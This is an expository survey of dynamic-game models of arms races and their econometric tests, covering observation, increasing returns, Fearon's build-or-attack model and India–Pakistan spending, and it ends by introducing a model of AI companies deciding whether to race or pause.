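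A more serious limit is that the result depends on the direction of the response. Figuières (2004), in *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games*, compared open-loop and feedback equilibria for a family of games with quadratic payoffs in which two players build up stocks. Feedback softens competition in the long run if each player's best rule is to invest more when the rival's stock is larger, and intensifies it if the best rule is to invest less. Figuières also shows that one can tell from the payoffs which case applies, without first solving for the equilibrium.

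Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race belongs to the first case. Figuières places several studies of competing firms in the second, including work by Reynolds on firms that invest in productive capacity. A firm in this case has a further reason to expand, because doing so can discourage its competitor from expanding. The same would be true of two states if a country facing a large arsenal gave up and spent its money on consumption. Brito and Intriligator had to exclude this possibility at high stocks. Each state would then build more weapons to discourage a rival that could observe its arsenal.

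Whether a country gives up as its rival arms depends on how it measures and values security. Suppose security is the ratio M/R of its own stock to its rival's, as in Bar-El and colleagues' model, and the country values it at the logarithm of that ratio. Since ln(M/R) = ln M − ln R, the rival's stock does not affect the value of another weapon, so neither side responds to the other and observation changes nothing. If the value of security levels off more slowly than a logarithm, a larger rival stock makes another weapon less attractive, and by Figuières's reasoning observation should then increase arms. If it levels off faster, observation should reduce them, but missile counts can't show which case applies.

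### A stock that harms both sides

The ranking also reverses when two countries share a single harmful stock. For pollution that crosses borders, van der Ploeg and Zeeuw (1992), in *International aspects of pollution control*, found that governments unable to commit in advance choose lower emission charges and pollute more. When one country emits more and raises the common stock, the other cuts its own emissions to compensate, so each leaves part of the cleaning-up to its neighbour.

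Yamaguchi's model of disarmament has this structure, because both countries dislike the total number of weapons, including their own. He compares cooperation with feedback rules and leaves out the open-loop equilibrium, which can be derived from his equations. Suppose each country would make 100 weapons a year if it did not mind the stock, wear and discounting are as before, and the weight on the harm from the stock is 0.25. The total settles at about 30 weapons under cooperation, 58 in the open-loop equilibrium and 148 under linear feedback rules. Under the feedback rules, each country makes one fewer weapon a year for every four in the joint stock, so a country that builds more makes the other build less. This response is as strong as the one in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's race but has the opposite sign.

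This reversal depends on which feedback equilibrium the countries play. De Zeeuw (2018), in *Dynamic Games of International Pollution Control*, reports that the open-loop equilibrium is better than the linear feedback one, but that a non-linear feedback equilibrium is better than both. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw had expected that restricting the countries to credible strategies would leave a single solution. They examined only linear rules, so their ranking for arms compares the open-loop equilibrium only with the linear feedback one.

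Yamaguchi finds that when two countries have different preferences, their joint stock can end up lower without cooperation than with it, and he takes this to mean that treaties are not always necessary. When their preferences are the same, feedback rules never bring the stock below its cooperative level. In the case he solves with linear rules, only one country minds the stock. The stock is then lower without cooperation if the discount rate in the joint plan exceeds the rate of wear plus twice the concerned country's discount rate. For example, if wear is 10 per cent and the concerned country's discount rate is 2 per cent, the joint rate must be above 14 per cent.

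The joint rate can be that high because the cooperative plan averages the two countries' discount rates. With an impatient partner, the joint plan gives less weight to weapons that will still exist in later years, while the patient country acting alone would have held back more. The finding applies when a country shares a plan with an impatient partner, so it gives no reason to think that two states with similar aims could do without a treaty.

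### Would either side let itself be seen?

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Competitive Model of Arms Accumulation* (1987), another version of the paper, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that verification lowers weapons stocks and raises welfare in both countries. They recommend that a treaty allow countries to observe each other's weapons, even if it sets no limits on them.

But a country that benefits from mutual observation may still want to hide its next weapon. In the feedback equilibrium, a weapon that the rival can see is worth 200 to its owner over its life, after subtracting the loss from the rival's response. A weapon that the rival never discovers is worth 533, so the owner would pay up to 2.7 times as much for it. McGuire noticed in the 1960s that the superpowers faced the same conflicting incentives. Bar-El and colleagues recommend secrecy and deception as ways for a country to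 gain an advantage without overinvesting in a long, open arms race.

Whether a country wants to hide its weapons depends on how its rival would respond to them. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, the rival responds to a larger arsenal by arming more. Countries therefore build fewer weapons when their stocks can be observed, but they also have a reason to conceal them. If a larger arsenal discouraged the rival instead, a country would want its weapons to be seen and might even exaggerate their number.

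Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw consider only complete observation and none at all. For an intermediate case, suppose that each country learns of the other's weapons five years late but keeps the same reaction coefficient. By the time a new weapon provokes a response, nearly 40 per cent of it has worn out, and discounting further reduces the weight the country gives to that response. The weapon is then worth about 376, and the stocks settle near 470, roughly halfway between the two equilibria. A full solution would let the countries adjust their reaction coefficients to the delay, so this figure is only a rough estimate.

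For observation to restrain arms purchases, both countries must also know about it. A government with a secret satellite can respond to its rival's purchases, but the rival does not expect the response and so has no reason to hold back. The government has to let its rival know that it is watching, and perhaps how well it can see.

### What a threat could add

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's feedback rules depend only on current stocks. A country cannot, for instance, stay disarmed as long as its rival does but threaten to return to the arms race for good after the first violation, because that requires remembering who broke the agreement. Figuières notes that if players can use memory and are patient enough, many outcomes become possible, perhaps including full cooperation.

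The example gives a rough idea of how patient the two countries would have to be. If both are disarmed and keep a permanent moratorium, each has a total discounted cost of 1,600/0.05 = 32,000. If both return to the feedback equilibrium from a disarmed start, the cost is 82,000. A country that cheated would begin that race with a lead, but even from the best starting position, 100 weapons against none, its cost would be 72,000 according to the value function.

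Even if a cheating government's secret weapons were free and it bore no other cost until its rival found out after T years, its total cost would still be at least 72,000e^(−0.05T). This exceeds 32,000 unless detection takes more than about 16 years. Two governments that could detect cheating sooner would have no reason to break the moratorium, as long as each believed the other would respond by resuming the race permanently.

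Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's conclusion that the moratorium is not sustainable therefore holds for countries that respond only to present stocks. If countries can also respond to past behavior, monitoring could do more than reduce the stocks from 667 to 250. But each country would have to believe that a violation would restart the race, and that is a demanding belief. After a violation, both would again prefer a moratorium to the race, so each would be tempted to forgive, and a country that expected forgiveness would have much less reason not to cheat.

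## Increasing returns and the option to attack: Brito and Intriligator 1999, Fearon 2011

In most of the models so far, two countries with given aims and costs have at most one stable equilibrium, and they build weapons without deciding whether to use them. In 1999, Brito and Intriligator argued that modern weapons can produce several stable equilibria. Fearon's 2011 draft lets each state attack the other in any period.

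### When the next weapon is cheaper than the last

Returns to scale are constant if doubling the resources doubles the output, decreasing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles. Brito's model has constant returns, since each weapon takes one unit of output however many the country makes. The quadratic costs in the differential games imply decreasing returns, because doubling investment quadruples its cost. Smith describes constant or declining returns as an implicit assumption of the whole Richardson paradigm.

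Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argue that this assumption no longer suits weapons that rely on electronics, computers and software. Suppose a guidance program costs 1000 to write and 1 to install in each missile. A country with 100 missiles pays 11 per missile for guidance, and a country with 1000 pays 2. Economists had considered increasing returns in weapons production at least since Hoag (1967), in *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions*.

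The earlier reaction functions assumed that a country buys weapons until the last one costs as much as it is worth. This rule can fail if each weapon costs less than the one before. Stopping at that point can then be the worst choice, because the country has paid for the expensive early units but not yet bought the cheap later ones. Its best choice may be to buy nothing or to buy a great deal, and a small change in the rival's stock can make it switch between the two. Brouwer's theorem, which Brito and Intriligator had used to prove that an equilibrium exists, does not cover reaction functions with such jumps.

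### Two equilibria from a fixed cost

In the following illustration, which does not come from their paper, the entire cost is fixed. A defence system costs 40 to develop and nothing to copy, so a country that pays for development has the whole system. Owning it averts a loss of 50 if the rival also has it, but brings a gain of only 30 if the rival does not. The table gives each country's result, with the first country's number first.

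| | Rival has the system | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Country has the system** | −40, −40 | −10, −50 |
| **Country does not** | −50, −10 | 0, 0 |

If both countries have it, neither wants to give it up, since doing so would lower its own payoff from −40 to −50. If neither has it, neither wants to develop it, since doing so would lower its own payoff from 0 to −10. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both countries prefer the one in which neither has it.

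Richardson's equations cannot reproduce this, because two straight lines that are not parallel cross only once. The fixed cost matters too. Suppose the countries could buy any share of the system at a proportionate price, and the first slices did the most good. Let x be a country's own share and y its rival's, with a benefit of (30 + 20y)(2x − x²), which again gives 30 or 50 for the whole system. The country buys until the next slice is worth its price:

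(30 + 20y)(2 − 2x) = 40, so x = 1 − 20/(30 + 20y)

The two countries' curves now cross once, at half a system each. If half a system does half the harm to the rival, both countries end up at −15. The fixed cost therefore creates two equilibria, one better than this outcome and one worse.

Brito and Intriligator draw a similar conclusion about arms control. Increasing returns can produce several stable equilibria, and if both countries are better off at a lower one, an agreement can move them to it. In the example, the agreement would need no enforcement, because a country that broke it alone would pay 40 for a gain of 30. The moratorium in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model would need enforcement.

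However, the increasing returns that make an early agreement self-enforcing can make a late one very hard to keep. Suppose that 25 of the 40 goes to development and cannot be recovered, and 15 goes to upkeep. Once both countries have developed the system, keeping it costs only 15 and is worth at least 30, whatever the rival does. The lower equilibrium no longer exists, so a treaty to scrap the system would need inspectors. Software is a particularly awkward case because it costs a lot to write and almost nothing to keep.

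Even before development, the two countries may not trust each other to hold back. In the example, a country should build if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to build. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study countries like these, which usually arm only if they expect the other to, and add a small chance that a country prefers to arm whatever its rival does. They find conditions under which this small chance makes an arms race certain.

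Suppose that in the example each country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 28 and 48, and only the country itself knows it. One country in ten has a cost below 30 and builds whatever the other does. But a one-in-ten chance of facing the system raises the system's expected value to 32, so countries with costs between 30 and 32 build as well. Now two in ten build, which raises the value to 34, and so on until every country builds, though nine in ten would have preferred that neither side had the system. *Arms Races and Negotiations* also finds that talks can help even if they aren't binding. If committed armers are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with talks in which an arms race is very unlikely.

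### Who dominates, and who sells

If we swap the two benefits in the example, the system is worth 50 to a country that has it alone and 30 to one whose rival has it too. At a cost of 40, each country wants the system only if the other lacks it. There are again two equilibria, but in each exactly one country has the system. This game is known as chicken, and Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, treat it as a model of pre-emption and deterrence. The earlier version is a stag hunt, in which mutual fear escalates into conflict.

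A power that moves first could keep its lead as in the game of Chicken, or through economies of scale, since the country with 1000 missiles pays less than a fifth as much for each guidance program as the country with 100. Smith reports the 1999 argument that increasing returns strengthen the dominant power in its chosen technology, which gives weaker actors reason to choose a different one, such as terrorist attacks. Neither curve in a diagram of missile stocks would then show the weaker side's response.

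Brito and Intriligator also expect increasing returns to create a trade in weapons. If two countries each need the same two programs and each program costs 1000 to write, they save 2000 between them by writing one each and exchanging copies. Rivals have reason to distrust each other's software, so it seems more plausible that a third country would sell to both, which Brito and Intriligator also mention. The seller spreads its development cost over two customers and gains from a race that perhaps neither customer wants.

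Brito and Intriligator concluded that the new paradigm should replace Richardson's model, but the multiple equilibria alone do not justify this. Their 1974 conditions already allowed reaction curves to cross three times under constant returns, giving two stable equilibria. The curves need only a stretch where each side more than matches the other, which increasing returns are one reason to expect. Specialization and trade make a stronger case for a new model, because Richardson's equations cannot represent them.

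Intriligator and Brito (2000), in *Arms Races*, added that future models must let countries make sophisticated projections of each other's stocks, and suggested that the theory of repeated games might provide a foundation. The two economists later modelled a race in which human, social and intellectual capital matters more than physical capital, and thought a stable equilibrium unlikely. In their view, Richardson's equations suit the Anglo-German naval race and the Soviet-American missile race because the cost of acquiring weapons was the main limit in both. Brito's upper bound on stocks also depends on that cost, so it is of little use if know-how is the scarce resource.

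This later conclusion differs from the 1999 one. A race with a high and a low stable equilibrium settles at one of them, and a treaty can move it to the other. If no stable equilibrium exists, nothing keeps the sides at the arms levels they agree on.

### Building and attacking in Fearon's model

In Brito's model and in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's, states choose how many weapons to build and the weapons accumulate, but states do not choose whether to go to war. Fearon found that other models included a choice to attack but let states arm only once, or did not let arms accumulate from one period to the next. His draft lets states arm repeatedly, accumulate weapons, and choose whether to attack.

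Each of two states has a fixed income per period. At the start of a period, both decide simultaneously whether to build one weapon. Each then sees the other's choice and decides whether to attack. Weapons last forever and cost nothing to keep. In the simpler version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, and otherwise loses. The loser gets nothing from then on, and the winner's income rises permanently.

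Suppose both states have A weapons. If one builds another and its rival does not, it can attack successfully when A + 1 is at least mA. Both states are therefore safe only when

A > 1/(m − 1)

Starting from no weapons, two equal and sufficiently patient states build in every period until they reach the first whole number above this level, then stop, and neither attacks. If an attacker needs three times the defender's force (m = 3), the states stop at one weapon each. If it needs 1.5 times, they stop at three, and if it needs 1.1 times, at eleven. In the limit as m approaches 1, the race never ends, but each state adds only one weapon a period, which is much slower than Richardson's compound growth.

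The equilibrium is Markov perfect, so each state's plan must also make sense after a mistake. Let income be 100, a weapon cost 50 and m be 1.5. Victory raises income by 80 per cent, and the discount factor is 0.9. If one state has five weapons and the other four, the stronger state cannot yet win, but it could with six against four. If the stronger state were sure to build, the weaker would build too, and the sixth weapon would be wasted. If the stronger state were sure not to build, the weaker would save its money, which would make building worthwhile for the stronger. Each state must therefore choose at random whether to build. In equilibrium, the stronger state builds about 0.6 per cent of the time and the weaker about 93 per cent, and the chance of war is less than one in 2000.

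When one state has two weapons and the other has one, the lead is also a single weapon, but the stronger state can win at once, and the chance of war is above 99 per cent. Falling behind by a given number of weapons is therefore much more dangerous early in the race than later.

Conquest must also be profitable enough to justify arming. With these costs, a victory that raised the winner's income by less than about 5.6 per cent would not repay the price of one weapon, and both states would stay disarmed. States arm in this model because of what each would do with an advantage, whereas in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model they simply dislike being behind.

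### Fighting to avoid the race

Fearon's second version makes the result of a war uncertain. A state with A weapons facing a rival with B wins with probability

Aⁿ/(Aⁿ + Bⁿ)

The exponent n measures how much a small lead matters. With four weapons against three, a state wins 57 per cent of the time if n = 1 and 64 per cent if n = 2.

With the costs and values already given and n = 1, both states can stop safely at three weapons. Allowing for discounting and the cost of reaching that level, each gets the equivalent of 86.45 a period. If instead both build one weapon and then fight, each has an even chance of winning and expects the equivalent of 86 a period, so they choose the arms race.

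With n = 2, the two states would each have to build six weapons before they could safely stop. That would leave each with about 76.6 a period, while the expected result of fighting at once is still 86, so they go to war in the first period. Neither state has misjudged the other, and both know that a binding promise to stay disarmed would give each 100. Each makes its best choice at every point, so optimization alone does not produce peace.

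Fearon points out that the expectation of an expensive build-up, rather than the build-up itself, causes war between equal states. War at the outset becomes more likely if military technology favours attack, or if states put more value on conquest. Cheaper weapons have no clear effect, because they reduce the cost of each step towards safety but increase the number of steps.

Upkeep makes the problem worse. The cost of maintaining weapons keeps the race within bounds in Brito's model, but in Fearon's it is also a reason to fight, because a state that wins a war no longer has to maintain its forces. In the example with n = 1, an upkeep cost of 1 per weapon per period raises the lowest safe level from three weapons to four, and at an upkeep cost of 2 no level is safe.

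### What a treaty can do when cheats can conquer

In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, a victim of cheating can always restart the race. In Fearon's model, when arms are below the minimum safe level, a single unanswered round of building can be enough for the cheater to conquer the victim, so a threat to retaliate later is worthless. Fearon concludes that arms control has no role in preventing the first build-up.

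This seems to contradict Brito and Intriligator, who saw arms control as a move to a lower equilibrium. The disagreement is over how much a country gains from having the system alone. In the fixed-cost example it gains only 30, less than the cost of 40. If having the system alone let it conquer its rival, the gain would probably exceed 40, and "neither has it" would stop being an equilibrium. The lower equilibrium can therefore sustain a treaty only if a temporary monopoly would not let a country conquer its rival.

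Fearon does see some uses for arms control. Suppose two states have four weapons each, and a change in technology then makes three each safe. If four against three would invite attack, neither state can cut alone, but both could safely cut at the same time and save upkeep. An agreement could also improve monitoring. If a state could build only half a weapon before its rival noticed and responded, the minimum safe stock in the simpler version would fall to half of 1/(m − 1). Monitoring works here by reducing the lead that a state can gain by surprise, whereas in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model it works through fear of provoking the rival.

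### States that differ

Suppose one state values conquest and the other wants only to be safe. The state that wants safety has a reason to build weapons only if its rival might build them, and the state that values conquest has a reason to build only if its rival might not. Neither can have a predictable plan, as in the case of five weapons against four, but here the uncertainty exists from the first period.

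Fearon calculated the results for five sets of values. In all five, both states could stop safely at two weapons. In at least 97 per cent of races, the security-seeking state builds one weapon, the greedy state builds none, and the race ends peacefully. The total chance of war is between about 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. An observer who judged intentions by the number of weapons would usually mistake the security-seeking state for the aggressor.

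The risk of war can rise sharply if both states build a weapon. In the most dangerous of the five cases, war breaks out in 0.5 per cent of races before both states have one. Once both do, the chance of later war is 46 per cent, though only about 2 per cent of races get that far. The total risk is about 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in an otherwise identical case in which the greedy state values conquest more. When the greedy state values conquest less, the security-seeking state is more tempted to save money and accept some risk. Such reversals may hold only within a narrow range, since a state that puts very little value on conquest does not arm at all.

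Fearon interprets the probabilities in the model as each side's uncertainty about the other, not as leaders choosing armaments at random. In this interpretation, which he borrows from the game theorist John Harsanyi, each leader makes a definite choice for reasons the other side cannot observe. On this reading, a race between unequal states can reach a point where neither side can be sure whether the other will keep building.

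If the states differ in how fast they can build, the faster one may attack in the first period. With n = 1 and a victory that raises income by 80 per cent, it attacks then if it builds more than 25 per cent faster than its rival. With a smaller advantage, both states are certain to build at first, and the risk of war comes later. Fearon calls this part of the analysis preliminary.

Fearon also considers two states that may each be greedy or security-seeking, where neither knows the other's type. In one case where each starts with a single weapon, a security-seeking state builds if it thinks the chance that the other is greedy is above about 13 per cent. Both types then build, so neither state learns anything about the other, and the race stops safely at two weapons each. Better monitoring makes each round shorter and cheaper, so a security-seeking state becomes more willing to arm on a slight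 suspicion.

In this model, arms are useful only for fighting or preventing a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, also lets arms influence how states settle disputes, which leaves more room for cooperation. States can limit their military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. When a state buys weapons to deter its rival, peace becomes less valuable to it, so the rival has more to fear and needs more weapons too.

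## The optimizing models tested on military spending

Few of the modellers discussed so far checked their equations against military budgets, but Gillespie and colleagues did in 1977. They assumed that one country follows Richardson's equation while its rival pursues a goal, derived the policy that best serves that goal, and fitted the result to the spending of three pairs of adversaries.

### One side chooses and the other reacts

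Writers on the balance of power hold that states care about their strength relative to their rivals', and Gillespie and colleagues expressed this goal as an "arms balance" objective function. The task is then what engineers call a linear-quadratic regulator problem, which is to hold a system near a desired state when its equations are linear and the penalty for missing that state is quadratic. As in Simaan and Cruz's game, quadratic penalties lead to a linear rule.

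The following stripped-down version is an illustration and not their own model. A country with arms M faces a rival with arms R, which follows Richardson's equation:

dR/dt = lM − bR + h

The country wants c weapons for each of the rival's, plus a margin e, and it minimizes the squared gap between M and cR + e. If it can set M freely and at no cost, it simply keeps M at cR + e. The rival's arms then change by

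dR/dt = (lc − b)R + le + h

The two stocks settle only if b is greater than lc. With l = 0.2, b = 0.3, h = 4, c = 1.2 and e = 10, the rival ends up with 100 weapons and the country with 130. If the country instead wants 1.6 weapons for each of the rival's (c = 1.6), lc rises to 0.32, which exceeds b, and both stocks grow without limit. Gillespie and colleagues attach great importance to a difference of the same form as b − lc in their own model.

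This is a control problem rather than a game, because only one country makes decisions. It knows how the rival reacts and plans accordingly, without considering what the rival wants or expects. The equilibrium at 100 and 130 depends on the rival's passive response of adding only two weapons for every three that the country adds. If the rival also made choices, and also wanted 1.2 weapons for each of the other side's plus a margin, each round of replies would multiply the stocks by 1.44, and they would grow without limit.

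Gillespie and colleagues had six cases, one for each member of each pair. The American case assumes that the United States plans while the Soviet Union reacts mechanically, and the Soviet case assumes the reverse, so the two assumptions can't both be true of the same years. The method can also reach opposite conclusions about stability for the two members of a pair, whereas in Richardson's equations stability is a property of the two countries together.

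### The data and the verdicts

The spending figures came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Pair | Years | Does the policy lead to a stable equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | 1947–1972 | No, for either |
| NATO and the Warsaw Pact | 1950–1972 | Yes, for both |
| Israel and the Arab states (Egypt, Syria and Jordan) | 1950–1972 | Yes for Israel, no for the Arab states |

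The equation was nonlinear in its coefficients, so Gillespie and colleagues used a computer to search for the values that gave the smallest error. They started the search from several random points and accepted an answer when the searches converged on it. They warned that the usual measures of statistical significance do not apply to such estimates. They looked for an equilibrium by varying the planning period from 50 down to 1 and checking whether the result stayed about the same.

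The contrast between the first two rows is hard to interpret. American and Soviet budgets made up a large part of their alliances' totals, yet the result reverses when the allies are included. The allies' spending may have steadied the race. But the series for the two superpowers also starts three years earlier, before the Korean War, and the Soviet figures were corrected for an accounting change around 1960. Gillespie and colleagues compared average spending in the four years before and after the change and subtracted the difference from all later years, which would also have removed any real increase at that time. They advised caution because of the quality of the equations' fit.

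Rattinger had explained a year earlier why conclusions about stability are fragile. Suppose that 60 per cent of any deviation in a country's arms survives to the next year, and that half of each year's unexplained disturbance carries over too. Even with unlimited data, an ordinary regression of arms on the previous year's arms would put the surviving share at 85 per cent, so the deviation would appear to fade by 15 per cent a year instead of 40. Short series can bias the estimate the other way, towards stability, and Rattinger knew of no analysis of what happens when the series is short and the race is explosive. Gillespie and colleagues reached the same conclusions with and without a correction for the carry-over, but they could do little about having only 23 or 26 yearly figures for each side.

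Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues later tried a different goal in *Deterrence and arms races*. They assumed that a nation wants to be able to absorb a first attack and retaliate, and again estimated the coefficients from defence spending. A good fit for either goal would not rule out the other, because a budget does not show what the government hoped to achieve with it.

### The search for a stable reaction

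Most researchers who tested arms-race models on data estimated the reaction equations directly. Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed this work in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. They concluded that there is little theoretical reason to expect the coefficients to stay constant over time, and that the evidence largely confirms that they don't. Smith wrote in 2020 that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in time-series data. Estimates change with the measure of spending, the exchange rate and the other variables in the equation.

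Early statistical tests revealed surprisingly little hard evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other, according to a research-grant summary on Grantome. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that Greek and Turkish military spending was linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model requires. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, had already dropped reaction equations for this pair and instead treated the race as a repeated game in which each country devotes either a high or a low share of its output to the military.

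Smith reports more evidence of a stable action-reaction process between the military budgets of India and Pakistan, in constant dollars from 1962 to 1997, than between those of other rivals. The relation seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Even before the breakdown, studies reached different results, as Sheikh and Aslam's review in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* (2015) shows. Hollist, with data for 1949–73, found that each country's reaction to the other was negative. Deger and Sen found that Pakistan responded to India in 1960–85 but India did not respond to Pakistan. Oren, covering 1947–90, found that each country spent more when the other behaved more aggressively, but less when the other spent more. Sheikh and Aslam also say that Dunne and Smith's extension of the data to 2003 gives some indication of a long-run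 relationship, which is a more favourable account than Smith's own.

Sheikh and Aslam's newer estimates cover 1972 to 2010. If each country's budget affects the other's within the same year, an ordinary regression cannot separate the two effects. They therefore used the generalized method of moments, which isolates each effect by using additional variables, in this case past spending. They found that Pakistan raises its spending by $0.45 for each extra dollar India spends, and that India raises its spending by $2.21 for each extra dollar Pakistan spends, and concluded that an arms race exists. Ordinary regression gave negative estimates, −0.17 for Pakistan and −0.94 for India.

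The published coefficients do not support the conclusion. Let P and I be Pakistan's and India's spending in the previous year, in millions of dollars, and ΔP and ΔI the changes since then. The two estimated equations are

ΔP = 217.24 − 0.1969P + 0.4524ΔI + 0.0311I

ΔI = −480.15 − 0.0687I + 2.2102ΔP + 0.4352P

Solving the first equation for ΔI gives the second, apart from rounding. India's supposed reaction of 2.21 is 1/0.4524. Its negative constant, which Sheikh and Aslam found puzzling because it implied friendly relations, is Pakistan's positive constant divided by −0.4524. The two equations therefore describe a single relationship between the budgets and cannot show how either country responds to the other. When Sheikh and Aslam regressed each country's change in spending on the previous year's levels alone, neither country's reaction was statistically significant.

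Governments may be responding to their rivals even when a study finds no reaction in their budgets. In the example based on van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, two countries start disarmed, can observe each other, and buy a constant 25 weapons a year each. A regression of one budget on the other would find no reaction, yet either country would respond at once if the other departed from its plan. The more accurately governments foresee each other's actions, the fewer delayed responses appear in their budgets.

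Dunne and Smith also question studies of pairs of countries because each country has to take account of the wider strategic setting as well as its rival. They add that researchers have concentrated on races in numbers of similar weapons because these are easier to estimate, though races in quality between unlike opponents, such as governments and armed groups, may matter much more.

### Several causes, one equation

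Sheikh and Aslam's result is an instance of the identification problem. A coefficient is identified if only one value of it is consistent with everything the researcher could observe, even with unlimited data. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, list it among the main issues in estimating such models, along with expectations and structural stability. Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, use a version of Richardson's model to introduce the distinction behind it. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the arms of two countries and X₁ and X₂ some characteristic of each, such as its income. Leaving out random disturbances,

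Y₁ = α₁ + β₁Y₂ + γ₁X₁

Y₂ = α₂ + β₂Y₁ + γ₂X₂

Here β₁ is the first country's reaction to the second. We can find β₁ because X₂ appears only in the second equation. If the second country alone discovers oil, and its arms end up 10 higher while the first country's end up 8 higher, then β₁ is 8/10 = 0.8. The inference fails if the oil also affects the first country directly, for instance by giving it a motive for conquest. Sheikh and Aslam's two equations contain exactly the same variables, so no variable directly affects only one country's spending.

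Researchers can answer some questions without estimating β₁ separately. Canen and Ramsay point out that the full effect of X₁ on Y₁, after both countries have responded, is γ₁/(1 − β₁β₂), which can be estimated as a single number. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.8, a rise in income that would by itself add 10 weapons to the first country's stock eventually adds about 28.

Even an exact value of β₁ would not show why the country reacts. In the example solved with the Riccati equations, a government that weighs costs, benefits and its rival's response arrives at a linear rule. A government that followed the same rule out of habit would buy the same weapons on the same dates. Smith notes that before the First World War Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest combined. This rule is as mechanical as any of Richardson's, but a government can adopt such a rule after careful thought.

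As with the budgets before 1914, domestic pressures or a common outside cause can produce the same pattern without either country reacting to the other. Suppose two countries each spend half as much as a third, whose budget goes from 100 to 110 and then to 121. Both spend 50, then 55, then 60.5. Each of these two budgets perfectly predicts the other, though neither government looks at the other's. The rapid growth of capital spending by AI companies is ambiguous in the same way.

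Canen and Ramsay argue that data alone cannot remove such ambiguity, because identification always depends on a model. Their example is the logit formula, a standard way to estimate the probability of an outcome. It can follow from a purely statistical assumption, a theory of individual choice or a model of a contest over a disputed good, and its coefficients mean something different in each case.

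### How to separate choice from reflex

If states choose their arms, as in Simaan and Cruz's game, Richardson's coefficients should shift predictably when costs, goals or information change. The table gives the predictions for the example above, in which weapons wear out at 10 per cent a year.

| Situation | Reaction | Fatigue | Grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.25 | 0.35 | 25 |
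| Cost of investment halves | 0.37 | 0.47 | 38.6 |
| Desired lead doubles | 0.25 | 0.35 | 50 |
| Neither country can observe the other | 0.30 | 0.40 | 66.7 |

(The last row describes the equation that would fit the two countries' open-loop paths.)

A habit that ignores costs, goals and information does not explain any of these changes. The second row also distinguishes choice from Richardson's idea of fatigue. If fatigue is weariness of the expense, it should weaken when weapons become cheaper, but in the model of choice it strengthens.

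In every row, the fatigue coefficient exceeds the reaction coefficient by 0.10, the rate at which weapons wear out. An analyst could test the optimizing model further by estimating that rate from weapons' service lives and comparing it with the difference between the coefficients. If states armed by reflex, the two would match only by coincidence. The match is exact only if each weapon offsets one of the rival's, so a mismatch might mean only that this assumption is wrong. Smith calls this the Duhem-Quine problem, meaning that any test of an arms-race model also tests the assumptions a researcher adds to make it testable.

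The analyst must also measure the change in cost, goals or information separately from arms spending, or the test is circular. If the grievance term doubles, anyone can say that the government must have wanted a larger lead, and then no result could count against the claim that the arms race was a deliberate choice.

The existing evidence cannot show whether deliberate choice explains the breakdown in the estimated relationship between Indian and Pakistani military spending. Optimizing models lead one to expect unstable coefficients. Once each country has a nuclear force that would survive an attack, for example, an extra tank on the other side may matter less, and the reaction should weaken. But the coefficients would also be unstable if the equations were wrong. A relationship that arose by chance, or because both budgets happened to grow together, would be likely to break down when new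 data arrived. To favour choice, a modeller would have to predict the direction and rough size of the change from a measured difference in costs or threats, and then find the same response in other rivalries.

### The equations as an organizing device

One reply is that economists use the equations to organize their thinking, as they use supply and demand curves, and don't expect them to hold exactly. Smith adds that arms races may be historically specific decisions with no general regularities to discover. McGinnis (1991), in *Richardson, Rationality, and Restrictive Models of Arms Races*, similarly blamed slow progress on rigid models and on researchers who interpreted statistical tests too literally and paid little attention to domestic politics.

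This is a reasonable defence of using the equations to think about a rivalry. But Smith also notes that a loosely specified model lets researchers keep changing measures, time periods and control variables until the results confirm what they already believed. The defence also cannot support claims that depend on the size of the coefficients, such as the conclusion that Israel's policy was stable and its neighbours' was not, or advice to a large nation on how much aid to give an ally.

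Dunne and Smith see a more modest use for estimates that pool many countries. Such estimates can measure the average response to a rise in another country's military spending, even if no single pair of countries has constant coefficients. That may be enough to calculate roughly what one government's increase costs its neighbours.

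## Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI developers that can race or pause

Companies that develop advanced AI also compete by building up a stock, in their case the capability of their systems. A more capable system earns its owner more and takes business from rivals. But capability may also grow faster than the means of controlling it and cause a disaster that hurts every company, a danger that most of the arms models leave out.

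Leaders of these companies have said they would like to slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. In September, Amodei publicly advocated "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced systems so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the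 leading companies.

Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

### Capability, safety and disaster

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time. If time is measured in years, one unit of capability is what a firm gains in a year of racing.

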